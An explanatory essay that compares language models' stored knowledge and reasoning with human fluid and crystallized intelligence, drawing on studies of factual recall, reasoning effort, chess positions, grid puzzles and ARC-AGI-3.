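Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and developers can improve performance only by raising it. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds produce much the same scores, but a model's breadth is good evidence of transfer in the deep world and mostly evidence of developer spending in the contingent one.

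The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on tools and software did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. A strong correlation between scores on it and the general dimension would favour the deep explanation. But, as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it.

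Another Epoch AI analysis compared pairs of benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) with pairs from different categories. The typical rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than their scores, was 0.79 within a category, only slightly higher than the 0.68 between categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates show higher correlations, so the release trend probably raises both figures.

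### Do the data contain a fluid and a crystallized ability?

If models had two abilities like Gf and Gc, different analyses should find roughly the same second dimension. So far they have found four different ones.

| Analysis | Sample | What separates the benchmarks besides general level |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
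| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Knowledge and reading against everything else |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Probably hard benchmarks against easier ones |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Tasks at which Claude does well |

The best evidence for a split is in Ilić and Gignac's correlations. Earlier, an invented example with two vocabulary tests and two figure puzzles showed that correlations can rule out a single factor. We can use the same method on two knowledge tests (law and health) and two mathematics tests (GSM8K and the test of algebra, statistics and econometrics). The knowledge tests correlate at 0.98 and the mathematics tests at 0.80, and the product is 0.78. Law and GSM8K correlate at 0.73 and health and the algebra test at 0.86, and that product is 0.63. One factor would make the products equal, so there must be at least two. If there are exactly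 two, they correlate at

√(0.63 / 0.78) = 0.90.

Most other pairs of mathematics tests in the data give values between about 0.8 and 0.9. In the human data of Caemmerer and colleagues, the loadings of Gf and Gc on g imply a correlation of about 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.80 between the two. Mathematics and knowledge are therefore only somewhat less separated among these language models than fluid and crystallized ability are among people.

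The data contain a small split between mathematics and other subjects, but it would be a mistake to call the two sides fluid and crystallized factors. The mathematics tests measure learned procedures as well as reasoning, and none of the 12 tests uses problems of a kind that the models are unlikely to have practised, so the data can't show whether the split reflects a difference between reasoning and knowledge.

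The failure to find a clear split between knowledge and reasoning does not show that models have only one ability. If laboratories with more money always improved both, the two could be completely separate inside every model and still correlate almost perfectly across models. No analysis of the scores could then tell them apart.

The most useful models for such an analysis would be pairs that share the same pretraining but differ in reasoning training or test-time compute. Most of the studies include few or no such pairs. Burnell and colleagues, and Ilić and Gignac, collected their data before September 2024, and Krakauer had four complete sets of scores from after that. Epoch AI had many recent models but kept only the best score for any model with several reasoning settings. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it removes the differences that would show whether more reasoning raises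 some scores and leaves others unchanged.

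## How knowledge and reasoning grow in language models

Researchers can compare models that differ mainly in one input. Some developers release two sizes of a model trained on nearly the same text, and many recent models can answer the same question with more or less reasoning. In these comparisons, recall of facts depends mainly on model size, and competition mathematics scores depend mainly on how much the model reasons per question.

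### What raises stored knowledge

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining. When a document contains the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, training adjusts the parameters slightly so that "Canberra" becomes more likely in that context. Each document that contains a fact causes another adjustment, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents causes far more of them than one that appears in three.

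A language model stores many facts in the same parameters, so the facts interfere with one another. According to one account, a network represents each concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and by about 0.01 in 10,000. If a rare fact has left a trace of strength 0.05, the overlap hides it in the 100-dimensional network but not in the 10,000-dimensional one.

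Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used this account to choose a formula for factual recall, although they acknowledge that the formula does not strictly follow from it. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real and accurate, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

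quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. On a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. The formula explains 60% of the variance, and model size alone accounts for 42 of those 60 percentage points.

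The pattern also appears within Meta's Llama family. The service fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter model, 63% from the 70-billion model and 72% from the 405-billion model. Larger models also recalled more obscure work. The papers that the 8-billion model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the largest model. Only 22 of the 215 references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

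According to the formula, ten times as many parameters help as much as about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. A new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones, so the number of works is a poor guide to how often any one fact appears. The result therefore doesn't show that repetition matters little. The study is also correlational and covers only one kind of fact, in English.

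### Why facts don't compress

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variance. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. For these, total parameters predicted knowledge better than the number in use (67% of the variance against 41%), which suggests that facts are spread across the whole network.

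Part of this neat relationship comes from how Li chose the questions. Li used six models of increasing size to help sort them into levels, and dropped any that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not. This selection favours a smooth rise with size.

Earlier research found that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months on standard benchmarks. If the same were true of facts, a model of a given size would gain about 15 points a year on Li's questions. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Three years of better training methods have hardly changed how many facts a model of a given size can hold.

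A fact takes a minimum amount of storage. If a museum was founded between 1500 and 2025, storing the year takes about 9 bits, because there are about 500 possibilities and 2⁹ is 512. Li cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such years, and in practice far fewer, because it also has to store grammar, skills and which museum each year belongs to. Reasoning cannot derive the year from other facts. A procedure such as long division, by contrast, takes a fixed amount of storage and works for any pair of numbers.

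Very small networks can have too few parameters to store all the facts they are trained on. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network with 1,930 parameters learned only 8.2% of a list of facts about capital cities, while one with 6,220 parameters learned them all.

### What raises reasoning scores

Pretraining text contains many worked solutions, in textbooks, forum answers and computer programs, and a model learns many of the steps by predicting them. In reasoning training, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the more successful solutions more likely. This strengthens habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or trying a second approach.

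Test-time compute lets the model use these habits. To work out 17 × 24 + 35, it can write down that 17 × 24 is 408 and then add 35. Longer problems need more such steps.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) can be used to compare the effects of size and test-time compute. The two models have about 117 and 21 billion parameters, and users can set each to low, medium or high reasoning effort without changing its parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without tools. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPQA is a set of advanced science questions, and MMLU is a broad set of exam questions.

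| Test | 21 billion, low effort | 21 billion, high effort | 117 billion, low effort | 117 billion, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |

At low effort, the larger model leads by 13 points in mathematics. At high effort, it leads by less than one point, but both models then score so close to the maximum that a remaining difference might not show. On GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, the lead shrinks only from 10.3 points to 8.6. The lead is widest in relative terms on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the larger model answers 16.8% correctly and the smaller one 6.7%.

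A newer pair of models shows the same contrast. DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, on 32 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion. With a large reasoning budget, Flash performs comparably to Pro on reasoning tasks. But on a corrected version of SimpleQA, even at maximum effort, Flash answers 34.1% of questions correctly and Pro 57.9%.

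Reasoning scores can rise quickly from one release to the next. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that Flash's successor reached a competitive programming rating of 3471, compared with 3289 for Flash and 3348 for Pro.

The effect of reasoning training is harder to isolate than the effect of test-time compute. Models write longer answers after the training, so the change in their scores reflects both effects. There is some direct evidence for factual recall. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, gave six open models this kind of training on factual questions. After two passes through the training questions, performance on new general-knowledge questions had improved by only 3.22% on average.

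### Can reasoning improve recall?

In principle, extra computation cannot supply a missing fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) state this as a theorem in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. If a model's parameters contain no information about someone's birthday, the model cannot gain any by computing from those parameters and the question.

In experiments with 14 models, longer reasoning mostly did not improve factual accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy on three sets of factual questions barely changed. Longer reasoning sometimes led to more wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points. In the smaller gpt-oss model, 95% of the new wrong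 answers were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

Yet turning reasoning on can considerably improve recall, even for questions that need no intermediate steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found this in *Thinking to Recall* by comparing the same models with reasoning on and off. They then replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the corrected SimpleQA was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean.

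The rest of the benefit comes from the content of the reasoning. A model that writes down related facts is more likely to produce the right answer, much as remembering a film's director can help someone remember its star. When Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model a short list of these facts, it regained most of the benefit. False facts made a wrong final answer more likely.

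The two sets of findings are compatible if a model can store a fact without always being able to retrieve it. Reasoning then helps the model retrieve facts, but only those stored in its parameters. The first stretch of reasoning usually helps most, and Zhao and colleagues note that reasoning can beat no reasoning even where further effort adds nothing. But the gains don't always stop at the same point. V4-Pro answered 45.0% of the corrected SimpleQA without reasoning, 46.2% at high effort and 57.9% at maximum effort. Apart from lucky guesses, it must have stored the additional answers all along. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, Li found an average gain of only 2.3 points, and individual results ranged from −11 to +17.3.

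A factual test therefore measures retrieval as well as storage, and a model's score can rise without its learning anything new.

### Does reasoning training carry over to other fields?

Some researchers expect reasoning training to improve models on problems very different from the ones they were trained on. Breaking a problem into parts and checking each step helps in law and medicine as well as in mathematics. If models learn these habits in a general form, reasoning training increases transfer, and the resulting ability is more like fluid intelligence than a collection of practised skills.

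There is some evidence that the benefits of reasoning extend beyond mathematics. Gekhman and colleagues found a benefit on recall questions, which are very unlike mathematics problems. OpenAI tested its larger gpt-oss model on MMLU in 14 languages, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved its score from 49.7% to 62.4% in Yoruba and from 59.9% to 72.3% in Swahili. The same change raised its score on a test of realistic health conversations from 53.0% to 57.6%. Among the 19 models in Krakauer's main analysis, two early reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, scored highest on the general component, although they were also among the newest.

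These results show that models can use reasoning in many fields, but not that training in one field caused the improvement in another. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other areas, so the training may have covered some of the tested fields directly. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, operating tools and following instructions, then used more than ten specialists to teach a single final model. If training in mathematics transferred fully to the other areas, most of the specialists would be unnecessary. Their use is weak evidence against full transfer, because training specialists may just be a faster way to the same result.

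A habit can also transfer to tasks where it isn't useful. In mathematics, it helps to propose an answer, find the mistake and try again. Models do the same with factual questions, where it introduces false statements. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract this, and still finish with a correct answer. Training then rewards the whole text, including the false statement.

Atmakuru and Goyal turned the false statements into multiple-choice questions to test the consequences. After training, the models chose their own earlier false statements 4.83 points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions not used in training. The effect was just as strong when the model had retracted the statement. Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the effect on ordinary answers may be smaller.

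The evidence so far supports limited transfer. Reasoning training seems to help models use their stored knowledge in many fields, but it adds little to that knowledge. A stronger test would be to take two copies of one pretrained model, train one of them further only on mathematics, and compare the two on unrelated subjects with the same amount of computation per question.

### How much text people and models meet

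V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are roughly 25 trillion words, by the common rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The total includes repeated passages, computer code and many languages.

The number of words a person takes in over a lifetime can only be estimated roughly, from assumed rates. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day, which takes a little over three hours at 150 words a minute, would take in about 880 million words over 80 years. An upper limit is easier to defend. Someone who did nothing but read for 16 hours a day, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 7 billion words in the same 80 years.

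| Person | Words met | How many times more V4-Pro has met |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 words a day for 20 years | 0.22 billion | 110,000 |
| 30,000 words a day for 80 years | 0.88 billion | 28,000 |
| Reading without a break for 80 years | 7 billion | 3,500 |

The table counts only words, though people also learn from sight, touch and acting on the world. Under any reasonable assumptions about word counts, V4-Pro was still trained on several thousand times as many words as a person reads or hears. If knowledge is learning ability times exposure, as in the simple model used earlier for people, V4-Pro would have to know about 28,000 times as much as a well-read 80-year-old to match that person's learning per word. Its knowledge may be far broader than any person's even if it learned much less from each word.

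### How far breadth can rank models

Comparing models with one another removes most of this gap, but the models need to be equal in size as well as exposure. DeepSeek's Flash and Pro learned from almost the same amount of text, and Pro remembers far more of it. The two still perform comparably on reasoning tasks when Flash has a large enough thinking budget. Most of the difference in knowledge is therefore a difference in storage, not in learning ability, as the simple model implies.

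In Li's data on 93 open models, size explains 91% of the variance in factual scores, which leaves 9% for everything else, including learning ability. If learning ability is unrelated to size, its correlation with the factual score can be at most 0.30, the square root of 0.09.

In the formula sA / √(sA² + sE²), a correlation of 0.30 means that all other influences together (sE) vary 3.2 times as much as learning ability (sA). The true correlation could be higher if larger models are also better learners.

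Comparing only models of the same size brings the correlation back up. If learning ability accounted for half of the remaining variance, the correlation would be √0.5, or 0.71. But that variance also reflects differences in training text and in how readily a model declines to answer. Li found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, probably because the later version refused more questions.

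Testers usually can't correct the factual scores of the best commercial models for size, because the developers don't publish the number of parameters. Li estimates that number from factual scores, to within a factor of about three in either direction. Those estimates can't be used to correct the same scores, because a model that was unusually good at learning facts would appear to have more parameters than it does.

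### Where models differ from people

Cattell thought that fluid ability comes first and that people build knowledge by using it. Developers train language models in almost the opposite order. A model absorbs trillions of words in pretraining and receives its reasoning training afterwards, when it already has nearly all its facts. Its breadth therefore can't come from reasoning skills it acquired later. But pretraining also teaches a model to reason to a degree, and this may help it learn from the rest of the text.

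People also learn while they work, as the boy with Horn's hospital puzzle would if he solved ten of them. A model's parameters normally stay fixed between updates, so if ten users bring it the same kind of puzzle in separate conversations, it does the full work ten times. The smaller gpt-oss model writes more than 20,000 tokens on average for each AIME problem, and solving one problem doesn't reduce the work needed for the next.

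Within a conversation, a model can reuse earlier work if the software keeps it in the prompt. The V4 models keep all their earlier reasoning during tasks that use tools. In ordinary conversation, the software deletes the reasoning and keeps only the answers when the user sends a new message. OpenAI recommends doing the same for gpt-oss.

The third difference is that a model can take in outside text much faster than a person can. Someone reading at 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read 750,000 words. A model that accepts a million tokens can take in about that much at once and answer questions on it, but it keeps none of it afterwards. This is a good substitute for stored knowledge when the user knows which documents matter, such as the manual for an unfamiliar machine. It cannot replace general breadth, because V4-Pro's training text was 33 million times longer than the longest prompt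 it accepts.

Search helps when nobody has selected the documents in advance. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, increasing the model's reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its share of wrong answers. Without the tool, the model lacked the information it needed, so nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged.

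Tools also reduce the advantage of size. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the larger gpt-oss model led by 4.0 points without tools and by 1.7 with them. On GPQA its lead fell only from 8.6 points to 6.7, so more stored knowledge still helped, perhaps because recognising relevant information requires some knowledge of the subject.

When a model can search, the range of questions it answers depends partly on how well it reasons about what it finds. This resembles investment theory, except that the model's parameters retain nothing from the search. A score for breadth with search is therefore better evidence of reasoning than the same score without it, unless the model can copy the answers from a page.

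## Experiments that try to separate reasoning from recall

Changing how much a model reasons shows what reasoning adds on a given set of questions. Some researchers change the questions instead, giving one model both tasks it has probably met many times in training and tasks it has almost certainly never met. They treat the difference between the scores as a sign of how much the model relies on recall. It is hard to find new tasks that differ from the old ones only in being new.

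### Chess positions in three grades of familiarity

Chess suits such an experiment because databases record how often a position has come up in real games. In *Trapped in the past?*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used these counts to test several generations of OpenAI's GPT models. They later renamed the paper *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* and added models from Anthropic and Google.

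The revised test has 1,500 positions, split equally into familiar, intermediate and unfamiliar. The familiar positions are well-known openings, each of which has occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The researchers made the intermediate positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the usual starting position, and kept only those not in the database. For the unfamiliar positions, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Many of these positions could never arise in a real game.

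Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend one move. The chess program Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, measured how much the move worsened the player's position. Stockfish rates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If it rates the player 50 ahead before the move and 150 behind after it, the loss is 200, or two pawns. The best move has a loss of zero, a loss under 10 is about as good, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

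They also scored two reference players, one that picks legal moves at random and Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself. Leela had two seconds per position, and its average loss was 25.

Each model gave its move in two notations. The table uses the notation that names the start and target squares, because the paper publishes the fullest figures for it.

| Model | Average loss, familiar | Average loss, intermediate | Average loss, unfamiliar | Illegal moves, familiar | Illegal moves, unfamiliar |
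|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 | 893 | 989 | 62.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 514 | 849 | 14.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 | 3.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 | 0% | 12.4% |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar, and newer models improved mainly on the positions that are easiest to recall. In the paper's main analysis, which uses the other notation, the average loss fell by 70% on familiar positions between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but by only 11% on intermediate positions and 6% on unfamiliar ones. The corresponding reductions in the table are 68%, 14% and 1%.

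On familiar positions, GPT-5's loss was 119 points lower than GPT-4o's, and 114 of those points came from making fewer illegal moves. Each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 points, so GPT-4o's illegal-move rate of 14.4% accounts for 144 of its 175 points of loss, and GPT-5's rate of 3% accounts for 30 of its 56.

Illegal moves explain why the models often did worse than the random player, which never breaks the rules. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 beat the random player only on familiar positions. When the researchers counted only legal moves, GPT-5 lost about a quarter as much as the random player on familiar positions but did no better on unfamiliar ones.

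Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini's average loss rose from 14 on familiar positions to 729 on unfamiliar ones, and Claude's rose from 35 to 830. Claude's result is partly due to format, because on 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions it started to reason in prose, against its instructions, and hit the limit on answer length. Excluding these cases lowers its rate of illegal moves on unfamiliar positions from 72.0% to 54.3%, still far above its 2.2% on familiar ones.

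### What reasoning changed

In the main analysis, moving from minimal to moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on intermediate ones and 65% on unfamiliar ones. The ratio of its loss on unfamiliar positions to its loss on familiar ones rose from about 16 to about 25. Pleiss and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorized.

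The ratio is a poor guide here because the familiar loss is so close to zero. The familiar loss fell from about 51 points to 12, while the unfamiliar loss fell from about 846 to 299. The difference between them therefore shrank from about 795 points to 287, even though the ratio grew. If reasoning mostly improved recall, we would also expect the largest proportional gain on the openings, but it was on intermediate positions, which the database doesn't contain.

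The paper also divides each percentage gain by the number of tokens GPT-5 used. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one, and the gain per thousand tokens was 22.5% on familiar positions and 3.8% on unfamiliar ones. But a loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play would have given only 29% and 6%, and most of the decline comes from the higher token count. The token counts are more informative. GPT-5 used five times as many tokens on an unfamiliar position as it did recalling or working out an opening move, and it still played worse.

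### When new positions are also harder

The unfamiliar positions differ from the familiar ones in more than novelty. Because their pieces stand on random squares, the side to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the intermediate ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most otherwise legal moves.

Depending on the model, positions in check account for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the most capable configuration in the study, made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check and in about 0.9% of the others. So it almost always found a legal move on a board it can't have seen, unless it was in check. The weaker models made more illegal moves as boards became less familiar, even when they weren't in check. GPT-4o's rate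 in those positions rose from 32.7% on intermediate boards to 51.7% on unfamiliar ones.

Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same on every board and a player who knows them should be slower on a strange board but just as accurate. They cite an experiment in which expert and novice players looked for checks shown in an unfamiliar notation. Both groups slowed down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. The comparison is suggestive, although spotting a check is much easier than choosing a move among twenty scattered pieces. Nobody tested people on the 1,500 positions, so the study can't show how often a club player would overlook a check in them.

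The engine's results are also ambiguous. Leela Chess Zero never made an illegal move, but it has the rules built in. Its average loss ranged from about 4 to 54 across the three grades. Some grades may be harder, or the engine may be unprepared for random boards because its self-play games start from the normal position.

The text format may add to the difficulty. A model splits text into tokens according to how common each string is, so it probably reads text describing a well-known opening in familiar chunks and text describing a random board in fragments. A person shown a picture of the board would not have this problem. Pleiss and colleagues argue that a system with good fluid ability should overcome it, but a model that misreads the board is reasoning about the wrong position.

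The researchers acknowledge that the study is observational and can't isolate the effect of familiarity. It still shows that models doing little reasoning apply the rules of chess much less reliably on strange boards, which is a serious weakness whatever the cause. It provides less evidence about models that reason at length, because GPT-5 was the only model they tested above its lowest reasoning setting.

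The January version equated recall with crystallized intelligence and reasoning with fluid intelligence. The later version, which has a new title, uses the terms memorization and generalization in its abstract instead. This is an improvement because human crystallized ability (Gc) covers learned skills as well as remembered answers. Someone who learned in childhood how a knight moves uses crystallized ability to move one legally on any board. An illegal move on a random board is therefore partly a failure of crystallized ability, even though the random boards were meant to test fluid ability.

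### One rule at many levels of difficulty

Another way to tell a learned rule from a remembered answer is to keep the rule fixed and change the case. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with DRE-Bench, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles introduced in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*. The model sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid.

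For each of 36 tasks, the researchers wrote one program that generates grids and another that computes the correct answer. A number in the program controls the difficulty, such as how far a shape must move, from 1 to 30 squares. A model that has grasped the rule should move the shape 20 squares as reliably as 3, while one that relies on resemblance to puzzles it has seen may fail when the distance is unusual. Remembering published answers doesn't help, because the programs can generate unlimited new puzzles.

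Yang and colleagues arranged the tasks in four levels, following a psychologist's classification of human reasoning problems. The levels are attributes (size, number and shape), space (moving, rotating and mirroring), sequence (sorting, categories and planning) and physical concepts (gravity, reflection and expansion). For five of their eleven models, the table shows the percentage of grids each model got exactly right.

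| Model | Attributes | Space | Sequence | Physical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 65 | 29 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 59 | 58 | 44 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 58 | 63 | 36 | 1 |
| o1, with reasoning | 62 | 59 | 29 | 3 |

QwQ is a reasoning-trained relative of Qwen2.5 with the same number of parameters, so the first two rows come close to the comparison that studies of the general factor lacked. Reasoning helped a lot on the two lower levels, less on sequences and not at all on physical concepts. But it wasn't necessary for doing well on sequences, where Claude 3.7, which Yang and colleagues ran as an ordinary model, had the best score.

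Accuracy at counting stayed high however many objects there were, but most models failed at planning as soon as a puzzle needed two steps. o1 took longer on harder planning puzzles but still got them wrong.

However, a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, because bigger puzzles also give it more chances to slip. An answer counts as correct only if every square is right. A model that knows the rule perfectly and copies each square with 99.9% accuracy will get a 10 × 10 grid right about 90% of the time, but a 30 × 30 grid only about 41% of the time. Two models that understand the rule equally well could have very different scores if one copies more accurately.

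The levels don't form a clean scale for machines either. On the easiest level, Claude 3.7 solved 65% of the size puzzles and 13% of the shape puzzles. On the next level, o1 solved 93% of the rotations and 7% of the symmetry puzzles. Most models' accuracy also depended on which way a shape moved. Claude 3.7 solved 95% of the puzzles when the shape moved down and 44% when it moved right. Yang and colleagues report that vertical moves are generally easier for models, but four of the ten models in their comparison did better on horizontal ones. A rule that works in one direction but not another is narrower than the rule a person would state.

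The physical puzzles require knowledge of how light reflects or how objects fall, so by the usual definition they don't measure fluid ability alone. But lack of knowledge can't explain the near-zero scores, since each of these models was trained on many explanations of gravity and reflection. The models failed to apply those explanations to a grid of coloured squares.

More reasoning can lower scores on a test of this type. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models matrix puzzles written as text with eight possible answers, and the models that allowed reasoning to be switched off did significantly better without it. The researchers think that long chains of reasoning let the wrong options distract the models. Changing a model's reasoning effort is therefore not a reliable way to raise or lower its fluid ability.

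### ARC-AGI and a very fast rise

ARC-AGI, Chollet's benchmark for fluid ability, uses puzzles that need no language and hardly any specific knowledge. The first two versions use coloured grids like those of DRE-Bench, but each puzzle has its own rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version. That team relied heavily on artificial training puzzles and on further training during the test. The third version, *ARC-AGI-3*, replaces grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. To check that the games are novel, the designers treat two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

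The designers score each level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful human tester needed by the number the model needed, and squaring the result. A model that needs 100 moves where people need 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the easy first one is worth a fifteenth of the score.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%. A model would earn the same score by completing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game in thirteen. Later that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. A model that completed every level with about 1.26 times as many moves as the human baseline would earn that score. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*,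 called the result "a meaningful step change" in both learning efficiency and performance.

The rise is strong evidence that a machine can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the scored games private and designed them to differ from the public examples, so Astra can't simply have remembered them. The foundation reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked them in its own shorthand.

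The rise doesn't show how much of Astra's ability comes from preparation for this kind of game. As with the earlier puzzles, a developer could train a model on games modelled on the 25 public ones. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. In their test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a grid by the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although nobody had mentioned ARC-AGI or its colours. After such preparation, each puzzle is still new to the model, but its developer has anticipated that kind of puzzle.

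The harness also affects scores about as much as the model does. Astra scored 99.9%, and cost less to run, with a different harness that keeps its internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in that harness with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

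Astra's parameters were the same in both runs, so its stored knowledge can't explain the 37-point difference. The most likely cause is memory within the game. A player who forgets why they made the last move has to work it out again, and wastes moves doing so. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures reasoning, record-keeping and preparation together. It doesn't measure the computation between moves, because only moves count.

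### Is machine reasoning bound to knowledge?

Chollet and colleagues conclude from their competitions that today's reasoning models can reliably automate a task if the pretraining text covers the subject well enough and if something can check the answers. Outside such subjects, they say, the models' reasoning fails, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. If they are right, a model's fluid ability is limited to the subjects its crystallized ability covers, and new subjects will need new data.

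Their examples are successes during 2025 in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles, which all have plenty of training material and answers that a program can check. The examples fit the claim but can't test it, because a model that reasoned well everywhere would also succeed in those subjects. Testing the claim requires cases where training coverage is poor and models fail while equally uninformed people succeed.

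ARC-AGI-3 seemed to be such a case in March 2026, when people could solve all the games but no model scored above 1%. Later that year, Astra closed much of the gap. A defender of the claim can reply that the developer had supplied the missing coverage by then, perhaps with artificial games. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and if every success counts as a sign of hidden coverage, no result could refute the claim.

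The chess results fit the claim better. Models played worst in the positions least like their training data, and they hardly improved there over several generations. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning found a legal move in 87.6% of the unfamiliar positions, which requires applying the rules to positions very different from those in any game it could have read.

Some systems solve puzzles without broad knowledge. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters and no pretraining, which solved 45% of the puzzles in a test on the first version of ARC-AGI. Another network, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters and solved 20% of them, training from scratch on each puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. Its designers did build some general knowledge about grids into its structure. Still, it shows that a machine can solve some abstract puzzles without learning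 from any text, and that the dependence on knowledge, where it exists, is a feature of language models rather than of machines in general.

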